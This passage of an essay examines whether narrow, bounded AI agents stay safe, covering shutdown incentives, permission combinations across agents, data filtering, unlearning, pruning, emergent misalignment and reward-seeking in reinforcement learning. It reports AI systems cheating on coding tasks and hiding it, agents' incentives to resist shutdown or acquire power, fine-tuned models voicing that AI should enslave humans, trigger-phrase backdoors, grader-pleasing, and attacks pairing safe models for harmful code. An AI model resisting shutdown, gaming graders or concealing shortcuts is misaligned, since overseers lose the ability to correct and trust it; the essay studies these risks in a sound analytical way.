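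*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, makes a similar argument about language models. It argues that developers train these models instead of designing them part by part, and that training them to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, hid the cheating, although neither they nor Anthropic wanted it to. The example shows that training can reward shortcuts nobody asked for, but it doesn't show a model trying to widen its access or role.

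Yudkowsky's first obstacle is mainly a problem for limits on what a model knows. An operator can withhold a tool without taking the model apart. A refund agent may know how to write malicious software, but it cannot run that software without an environment that executes code. But the operator needs a boundary with no flaws that the model can find, and a more capable model will find more.

### Does a bounded task remove the incentive to gain power?

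Researchers call Yudkowsky's second obstacle, the usefulness of power and resources for almost any task, instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the idea, inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things. Applied to bounded agents, the argument has two premises:

1. More resources and freedom from interruption raise the chance of completing almost any task, including a narrow one.
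2. A capable agent takes the actions that most raise its chance of completing its task.

It follows that a capable agent will acquire resources and resist interruption even if its task is narrow. Drexler exempts bounded services from this conclusion. Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute), gave a counterexample in his 2017 talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*.

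Soares argues that an agent may still have reason to keep working on a task that looks bounded. His example is the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. In his version, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it maximises its expected score. Extra water earns nothing once the cauldron is full, but the broom can never be completely certain that it is. Even at 99.9% certainty, a broom with resources to spare can raise the probability slightly by fetching more water, in case there is a leak. It also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off too early. Soares warns that even a system whose main task really is bounded may contain an open-ended subprocess, such as one that keeps trying to improve its use of memory.

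Developers can weaken this incentive by penalizing effort. Once the broom is 99.9% certain that its task is done, further work can add at most 0.001 to its expected score. If each bucket lowers the score by 0.002, the broom does best by stopping. Drexler's penalties for computing and unintended effects work in the same way, but they cover only what developers have thought to measure. For example, a broom penalized only for the buckets it uses could still divert a river into the workshop.

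Alternatively, developers can set a threshold, such as having the broom accept any plan with a 95% chance of success. The broom then gains nothing by raising the probability further, but a plan that floods the whole workshop also meets the threshold. Yudkowsky therefore lists further restrictions as open problems. One is making a system avoid large effects of any kind. Another is conservative planning, which limits a system to plans similar to those people have already approved. For example, a conservative planner that had seen burritos would make more by cooking them rather than by using nanotechnology.

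A reliable stop button is hard to design. If an AI broom's task is to fill a cauldron, its developers could count being switched off as a success whenever someone presses the button, but the broom would then have a reason to get the button pressed if that were easier than filling the cauldron. They could instead adjust the scores so that the broom gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. The broom would then leave the button alone, but it would also have no reason to keep the button working and would accept an update that deleted it. In 2017 MIRI knew of no method that avoided both faults.

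A fixed deadline avoids this problem because the stopping time doesn't depend on anyone's decision. It also makes long schemes pointless, but not short ones. Suppose an agent's score is the number of minutes it works on a 60-minute job, and someone stops it at the start with probability q. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected score is 60(1 − q). If it can spend 6 minutes making sure that nobody can stop it, it scores 54, which is better whenever q is above 10%. For an agent that runs for a year, the same 6 minutes are worthwhile if q is above about 1 in 88,000.

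A bounded task weakens an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown but usually does not remove it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that, for any goal that takes time, early shutdown lowers success by definition. The paper calls this "an incentive, not a prediction" because the argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size.

Some philosophers doubt that the incentive predicts much behaviour. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that neither the leading informal argument nor the main mathematical theorems establish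 the third claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that agents will resist shutdown.

Thorstad also expects language models to understand instructions too well to pursue them whatever the consequences. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do several hours into a difficult task. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) argues that the criticisms leave the safety concern in place but change what researchers need to show by experiment.

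Limits on scope can also fail without causing a catastrophe. For example, a refund agent exceeds its scope if it keeps access to customer records in case they prove useful later. Thorstad's objections to the claim about catastrophe do not rule out such small failures.

Tight permissions may reduce an agent's incentive to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, with goals unknown to an observer. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful whatever the goal, but in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goal. An agent choosing between access to the shop's warehouse system and access to its mailing list is probably in such a situation. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining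 absolute or near-absolute power. A refund agent that can only use a capped tool has no such chance, at least while the containment holds.

### Can bounded services compete with a single agent?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo combines the two kinds of worry in his objection to Drexler's services. He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. His doubts concern the longer term. He largely accepts Drexler's forecast that, in the near future, services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI.

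Many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. A neural network can learn its own internal divisions, which Ngo notes already worked better than having people design the parts. But Drexler's model requires each service to have a specific, known task. Without that condition, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

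The services would also need many of the same abilities, just as people use many of the same abilities for different tasks. Merging the services into one system would then be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks without retraining.

Ngo also sees a problem in how services work together. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategy, or on how another system carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then combine its narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts, with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Even without such a goal, a service that coordinates all the others would be hard to keep bounded, because it would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow long-term plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator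 out of bounded services too. They would then disagree about how well such a divided system can compete.

Language models have settled part of this disagreement. Ngo was right that it is efficient to put many abilities into one system. But the jobs can still be kept separate, because the same model can run as thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and permissions. In 2023 Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable than collections of bounded services. One answer is that an owner might pay a great deal for an agent that makes money any way it can with hardly any supervision, which no such collection quite offers.

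Since 2023, companies have turned their language models into agents on a large scale, as Gwern predicted. The same general models also do many narrow tasks, which fits Barak's and Drexler's accounts better than the view that intelligence and agency must grow together.

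## Whether a collection of narrow agents stays narrow

A team of agents with narrow permissions may still be able to do things that none of its members can do alone, because the agents pass each other data and requests.

Suppose the online clothes shop adds three agents. A records agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the shop. An email agent can send email but has no customer data. A scheduling agent can set up jobs for the other two but can neither read records nor send email. An employee asks for a weekly sales update to go to an outside marketing firm. The scheduling agent sets up the job, the records agent supplies a list of recent buyers with their addresses and purchases, and the email agent sends it. The shop now discloses customer data every week, although no agent has exceeded its permissions.

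### How permissions combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal account of cases like this. Let cl(A) be everything a system can eventually do if it starts with the set of capabilities A. Some capabilities appear only when several others are present together. At the shop, disclosing records requires both reading them and sending email:

cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

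cl({read, send}) = {read, send, disclose}

The connected system therefore has all the permissions of its parts, plus whatever those permissions make possible together. Spera uses a three-element example of this form to prove that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include an unsafe combination, regardless of which agents hold them. Reviewing the agents one at a time cannot reveal a combination spread across several of them, and reviewing them in pairs can miss one that needs three permissions.

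Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security engineers have studied the problem for decades. He examined 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks in which AI systems used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure shows that combining capabilities is common but doesn't measure how often the combinations are dangerous. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on his method of checking for dangerous combinations.

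Another of his theorems, that each added capability brings a smaller gain than the last, is wrong. In his own example, either permission alone adds one capability, but the two together add three. The most recent permission a shop grants can therefore matter more than all the earlier ones.

Pooling every permission is a worst case, because it assumes that agents can pass anything to each other. If nothing from the records agent can reach the email agent, the shop's data stays inside. But indirect links are easy to miss. In AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share files and a group chat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, recounts how OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts there. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file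 with a matching name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, so the file spread the error without any agent sending a message. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

The number of possible chains also grows much faster than the number of agents. Three agents that can all call each other can form 12 chains of two or more agents, five can form 320, and ten can form about 9.9 million. Most of these chains are harmless, and a program doesn't need to try them all. Given a complete list of rules about which capabilities produce which others, it can quickly compute everything a set of permissions makes possible. Writing that list is the hard part, because when agents exchange free text, nobody can foresee everything that one agent's message might lead another to do.

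### Safe parts, harmful combinations

AI systems can be combined by someone who neither built nor deployed them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) was an early demonstration, pairing capable models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models that often comply but lack the skill to succeed. On one set of harmful programming tasks, the pair with the largest gain succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The capable model produced nothing harmful itself, and nobody had to defeat its safeguards. The models are now old and GPT-4 graded the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

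In that experiment, an attacker chose which models to combine. A later paper, *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025), studies agents that an organisation has deliberately separated, each with a table that reveals little by itself. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another knows who bought which medical products, and another holds insurance claims. By questioning all of them, an attacker can infer that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for heart trouble, even though none of the agents holds that fact.

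Patil and colleagues tested several defences in 119 scenarios, some with harmful aims and some with legitimate ones:

| Defence | Sensitive requests blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step about the request | 31–39% (two of the three models) | 64–76% |
| Each agent also infers what the questioner is trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents pool their records of past questions and vote, and one objection is enough to refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

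The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so these results are close to a worst case for leakage. Voting gave the best balance, but it works by showing every agent what the others have been asked. Hiding this information to keep agents narrow makes it harder for them to notice an attack spread across the group.

A numerical limit on each agent has a similar weakness. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that work in sequence, with a cap on how much each one's output reveals about its own sensitive data, measured as mutual information. Even if every agent stays under its cap, the final output can reveal much more than the individual caps suggest. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that of all the privacy problems it covers, this kind of combined leak is the one that controls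 on individual steps address least.

### General capability in a network

Combining agents can also produce useful abilities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall well short of it. In its example of a financial report, a coordinating agent asks one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and another to analyse them with code, then writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if no member could do so alone.

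The Google DeepMind researchers cite Drexler's services as a precedent but are most concerned about networks that nobody designed as a whole. They expect cost to encourage such networks, since the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Shared communication standards then let agents find and hire each other. General capability could build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. People might not notice, because tests of individual agents would not detect the change. A rule like Aguirre's, which prohibits systems with a certain combination of properties, would therefore have to cover networks as well as single agents.

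Tomašev and colleagues propose confining such agents to a controlled market rather than letting them take part in the existing human economy, as they would by default. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) had already distinguished permeable markets, whose agents can affect the outside economy, from impermeable ones, whose agents cannot. Tomašev and colleagues favour a permeable market in which operators define and monitor every channel to the outside.

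Several of their controls apply to the connections between agents. Each agent would have a registered role that determines which tools and data it can use, and an identity tied to a legal owner. Firewalls would divide the market, so that an agent that runs code could call one that reads data only through a monitored gateway. An agent might have to put down a deposit before a risky task and lose it if an overseer found malice or negligence. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity suddenly surged. Overseers would also look for clusters of agents that were starting to work as a single, more capable system.

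These controls would sit alongside safety requirements for each agent, human oversight and outside regulation. Tomašev and colleagues admit that many of them still need development. They also describe a conflict that better engineering may not remove. The market is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel for doing so is also a possible route for harm. The volume of activity could overwhelm human reviewers. Safety checks may make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, and whoever runs the central infrastructure could abuse it.

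The most impressive result from a team of agents so far came from copies of one general model, not from a mix of specialists. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents, all running on the same unreleased model, proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Whether this was possible had been an open question for roughly 90 years. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and exchanged 2.7 million messages along the way.

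People did some of the coordination. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. The researchers then passed that solution on and moved agents over from other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The proof also owed a great deal to earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

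OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a single agent, so outsiders can't tell how much the team of agents added to what the model could do alone. But the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on the problem in 88 hours. That is about 410,000 a second, far more than one run of a model could write.

The result is therefore weak evidence about whether narrow specialists add up to a general system, but it shows a weakness in limits on each agent's time and money. Quanta Magazine reports that the computing cost an estimated several million dollars. Spread over 10,000 agents, that is a few hundred dollars each, which could look like a modest budget for one bounded task. An operator who wants to limit the whole effort has to cap the number of agents and their total spending as well. Reid and colleagues recommend such caps for agents that can start other agents.

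### Putting limits between agents

Dividing work among agents also has a safety advantage. A single agent that reads the records, decides whom to contact and writes the emails may give the shop no chance to step in along the way. If separate agents do these jobs, the shop can inspect, log and restrict what passes between them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulating visible transactions is easier than aligning a hidden thought process.

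A collection of narrow agents works best when the agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot forwards the request as a sentence, the booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the booking agent sees that the departure airport and cabin class are blank and asks for them. Agents can still misunderstand a form if two organisations mean different things by a field such as "deadline".

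The clothes shop could prevent its weekly disclosure by using a form that lets the records agent pass on only an order number and the name of a message template. Ordinary software would then look up the address and send the message to that customer alone. The email agent would never see the customer list, so no request could make it send the list to anyone.

Putting the limit in software also avoids relying on a model to withhold information it has identified as sensitive. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites a study in which models recognised sensitive content 98% of the time but leaked it in about a third of interactions. The paper proposes deciding what to pass on based on who will receive it. For example, a delivery agent needs a customer's address, but an agent that analyses sales does not.

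The requests that agents make to each other need limits, as does their access to data. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. Reid and colleagues recommend reducing authority each time one agent delegates to another, and having software check it again at every sensitive action. The scheduling agent could then ask for a sales total, but it couldn't get customer records by asking an agent allowed to read them.

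Restricting which other agents each agent can contact also makes the system much easier to check. If ten agents stand in a line and each can pass work only to the next, there are 45 possible chains, compared with 9.9 million if any agent can pass work to any other. The operator gives up some flexibility, since an agent can no longer ask whichever other agent is best suited to help.

Separate parts are also easier to replace. If the email agent performs badly, the shop can substitute another that accepts the same form, without changing the rest. But using one agent to check another is less reliable than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

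Even with good interfaces, the operator has to test the assembled system. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a sandbox, then adding more and introducing faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted message, to see whether the damage spreads. There is no standard method for such tests yet, and they are expensive. Testers need many runs because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and agents may change their behaviour as they respond to each other.

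All of these measures require someone with the authority to impose them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can set all the permissions, see all the messages and shut everything down. The case for composition is strongest here.
- **Several organisations share a set of rules.** Each controls only its own agents, so they need common forms, identities and logs, as well as joint tests. If one organisation's agent discloses data or agrees to a purchase, that organisation cannot undo it alone.
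- **Agents meet in the open, with no common authority.** An organisation has to assume that any agent it encounters may be hostile.

Most current systems are in the first group and have few connections. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely designed their agents to work together, except in coding tools that divide a job among several agents. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, which passed the whole case on when it finished. People therefore have little experience so far of controlling large networks of agents with different owners.

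A shop can end up in the third situation without choosing to. If a customer sends their own AI agent to argue for a refund, the shop's refund agent becomes part of a system that the shop can't fully inspect, test or shut down. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest giving the shop's agent very few possible actions and a fixed procedure to follow. This makes the shop's agent less flexible but leaves a hostile agent less to exploit.

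## Experiments on making models narrow

The controls in the clothes shop's network of agents are all outside the models. If a hostile message gets past the controls, it reaches a general-purpose model that can still write software or answer questions about chemistry. Such a failure would matter less if the model itself were narrow, because the agent would lack the skill to do much beyond its job.

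Developers who try to narrow a model aim either to remove a single dangerous subject from an otherwise general model or to keep a single useful skill and remove everything else. The second aim has turned out to be much harder.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. If developers remove the documents on a subject beforehand, the model should never learn that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

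The filter has two stages. First, ordinary software compares each document with a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the collection, go straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, then estimates whether each of the remaining documents contains the unwanted material. A history of hospital hygiene, for example, might use several of the listed terms and still pass. Because the word list clears most documents, the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

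The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the whole collection. The strictest filter dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the main collection, without using the classifier. A milder filter used the classifier in the last phase of training and dropped about half as many documents in that phase.

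Testing whether a model is ignorant of something is surprisingly hard. The standard test for this subject offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not decline.

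The researchers also trained the finished models on the missing subject to see how easily they would learn it. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times as much training as models could withstand when the researchers had suppressed the knowledge after the original training. This is likely because suppression leaves most of the knowledge in place, so further training only has to remove a thin layer of new behaviour, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

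Teaching the filtered models false biology as well did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite scientific texts to include errors, then added the altered texts to the training data. This often raised the models' test scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false texts still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

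A more serious weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a scientific paper, and the filtered models also did well when given the abstract. An agent with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its model never learned, so an operator who relies on filtering has to restrict the agent's tools as well.

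This weakness can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could keep sensitive material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. The company could give a vaccine laboratory access, for example, and withdraw it much more easily than it could remove knowledge from a trained model.

Filtering probably works best for subjects with their own vocabulary. Persuasion and deception appear throughout novels, news and ordinary correspondence, so a filter strict enough to keep them out would remove much of the text that makes a language model useful. The models in the experiment also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from neighbouring fields.

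### Removing knowledge after training

Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch. Machine unlearning instead starts from a finished model and two sets of examples, one of material the model should forget and one of material it should keep. Developers then train the model further to change how it processes the first set without changing how it processes the second.

Circuit breaking is one of the strongest methods. When a model reads text, the network produces a pattern of activity, a long list of numbers that later layers use to work out a response. Circuit breaking adds a small set of new weights and trains them on both sets of examples. For text on the unwanted subject, the training pushes the pattern to be at right angles to the original, so that later layers can no longer get the same information from it. For other text, the training keeps the pattern close to the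 original. A variant also disturbs the model's internal activity during training to make the unwanted answers more likely, and trains the model not to give them even then.

In O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did, as long as nobody changed the model afterwards. Unlike filtering, it also kept models from answering questions on the unwanted subject when the answer was in the text they were given. But unlearning tends not to last, because further training, even on unrelated text, can often bring the knowledge back.

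Further training can undo unlearning. Customers cannot do this if a company keeps the model on its own servers and does not let them train it, but anyone can once the company publishes the weights. Filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best overall protection in the experiments, but no combination withstood both retraining and a supplied text containing the answer.

Neither method produces a narrow model. Even with the strictest filter, a model still learns from more than 90% of the collection, including all the poetry and most of the programming. The shop's refund agent needs a model that is good at refund correspondence and little else.

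### Keeping one skill and dropping the rest

The obvious way to get such a model is to train it only on refund correspondence. AlphaFold shows that training on specialised data can make a model extremely good at one thing. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a puzzle made of zeros and ones to identify a reason this approach sometimes fails.

In the puzzle, a network receives four switches followed by 64 digits. Each switch stands for four fixed positions among the digits, which the network isn't given. It has to determine whether the positions for the switches that are on contain an odd or even number of 1s. With one switch on, the answer depends on 4 digits, and with all four on, it depends on 16.

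The researchers trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four easy versions and the hard one, and 27 learned the hard version within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks they then trained on the hard version alone learned it within 2 billion examples. The mixture worked better even though only one in five of its examples was hard.

The likely explanation is that a network trained on the mixture first learns to solve each group of four digits. It can then solve the hard version by combining four answers it can already compute, instead of learning a rule about all 16 digits at once. Networks with two hidden layers also did better than networks with one, which learned the hard version in only 19 of 40 runs and took much longer. This fits the explanation, since the first layer can solve the parts and the second can combine them.

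Odd-or-even puzzles are an extreme case because a network gets no reward for being partly right. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 digits can still only guess the answer. In most real work, partial understanding gives partly correct results, and a learner can improve from there. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text.

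Still, a refund agent would sometimes benefit from broad learning. If a customer writes that a dress arrived the day after her sister's wedding, the agent needs to know about weddings to understand why she doesn't want a replacement. A collection of refund emails might contain too few such cases to teach this.

A developer can instead start with a general model and transfer the desired skill to a smaller one. One method, distillation, trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher" on examples of the chosen task. The other, pruning, removes parts of the large network itself. The developer estimates how much removing each neuron would change the error on the chosen task, removes the neurons that matter least, and trains the remaining network further to recover lost performance.

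Michaud and colleagues pruned networks that had learned to solve two unrelated sets of their puzzles. They removed as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the network's skill at the first set. A little further training often brought back part of the second skill, because the network had spread both skills over many of the same neurons. The skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random numbers at the start of training.

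The researchers could separate the skills by adding a penalty before they pruned. They trained the network on the wanted skill to minimise

error + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights), summed over the neurons,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the square root, the training would mostly shrink large weights a little. With it, the training can bring all of a neuron's weights to zero together, so the network concentrates the wanted skill in fewer neurons. In the network they examined after this treatment, the unwanted skill did not come back at any level of pruning.

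Michaud and colleagues had less success with language models. They pruned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, pruning gave better results than distillation or training a new model from scratch. But after some further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed to matter least for Python. If the model's Python skills were located in particular neurons, random removal should have done more damage.

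The researchers also did not measure how well their pruned language models still performed other tasks. The experiment therefore shows how to make a model smaller, which saves money, but not whether the smaller model is confined to Python. A developer who wants confinement may prefer distillation to pruning, even though it needs more data, because a new student network starts with no hidden skills. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues suppressed abilities more robustly by using distillation on filtered data, though only in models with up to 500 million parameters.

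Other researchers think networks are more orderly than this. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. Cammarata examined a model with 32 billion parameters and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If he is right, it should be easier to understand what a network does, but cutting it down to one skill could still be hard. For example, a neuron that only tracks whether a bracket is open would be useful for Python, algebra and ordinary prose, so it wouldn't belong to a single field.

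Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a model's generality comes from many separate circuits, each for its own kind of task, or from one unified method of reasoning. Their experiments don't settle this. If the circuits are separate, developers should in principle be able to copy the few that a job needs. But if generality comes from one unified method, as Yudkowsky's argument about general machinery suggests, a narrow model may never be as good at its job as a general one.

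### Narrow training can change general behaviour

Most operators who train a model for a particular job instead fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of the job. One would naturally expect a small set of examples about one task to change how the model does that task and little else.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported an exception. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples was about ethics, people or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while the original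 GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

Other versions of the experiment showed that the code alone was not responsible. The same flawed code had almost no effect on the model's other answers when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and neither did training on secure code. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

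The effect can also stay hidden from testers who don't know what triggers it. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but almost never when the phrase was absent.

Later work supports the explanation in terms of character. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that grew stronger after this kind of training. The most important one was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Although the training had changed the model's behaviour broadly, a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore it.

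Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues then asked why the model learns a general solution when a narrow one would fit the examples equally well. They fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, and the models became broadly misaligned. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not confine the misalignment to medicine. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise any change in its answers on other topics. The general solution also fitted the training examples better for a change of the same size in the model's weights, which helps explain why models learn it first.

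Their penalty is useful beyond this odd case because it shows that developers can keep the effects of training narrow if they explicitly train for it. This requires examples from outside the task, so developers have to decide in advance which other behaviour to protect.

Training on secure code did no harm, so an operator with good examples has less reason to worry, but real records are rarely all good. Suppose the clothes shop fine-tunes a model on old refund emails in which staff routinely told customers with valid claims that they were too late. The model might learn the shop's tone and refund rules, but also to cheat customers when that saves money. Nobody has shown that this happens with refund emails, but the shop could check by testing the model on subjects unrelated to refunds.

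Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and openness to correction in fields including health, law and engineering, and trained a model on them with reinforcement learning. The model improved on over 80% of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, compared with a model that had the same amount of other training. The conversations covered many fields, so this was not narrow training, but the result suggests that these models generally carry behaviour they learn in one setting over to others.

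### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for success. Companies train their models on varied tasks and settings, called environments, because they want skills that carry over to new ones. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical account of which traits spread during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

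An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about how it will be graded, S its average reward when it does so, and L its average reward when it simply does the task using skills it learned in that environment. Its expected reward is

p·S + (1 − p)·L.

Training raises p as long as S is greater than L. But practice also raises L, and once L reaches S, reasoning about the grader gives no further advantage.

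Suppose a developer has 10,000 training attempts to use. If all of them are in one environment, the model gets a lot of practice at that task, and L rises quickly. If the developer spreads them over 100 environments, each task gets only 100 attempts. But a habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so it still benefits from all 10,000. L therefore stays below S for longer, and p has more time to grow. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win.

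This depends on two assumptions, that reward-seeking earns more reward than honest work at first and that it transfers to new environments more easily than other skills do. Many harmless abilities also transfer well. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in a wide range of environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader, and developers vary the training to encourage abilities like it. Apollo Research tested its framework in experiments with several training pipelines and models, so the framework rests on more than the toy model. But it predicts the direction in which training pushes a model, not how far a particular company's model has moved.

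The direct evidence on that is mixed. In July 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained each version further on invented documents saying that its grader liked one thing and someone else, such as its users, liked another. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. A course project on one open model can't overturn the result for o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. The two models' training differed in too many ways to show whether variety explains the different results.

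If the prediction is right, developers have a reason to train narrow agents on narrow tasks. An agent trained only on refunds would have little chance to develop a general habit of pleasing graders. It might still learn a bad shortcut, such as closing requests without answering them if its score depended on the number it closed. But the shop would have a good chance of noticing, because the problem would occur in work it checks every day.

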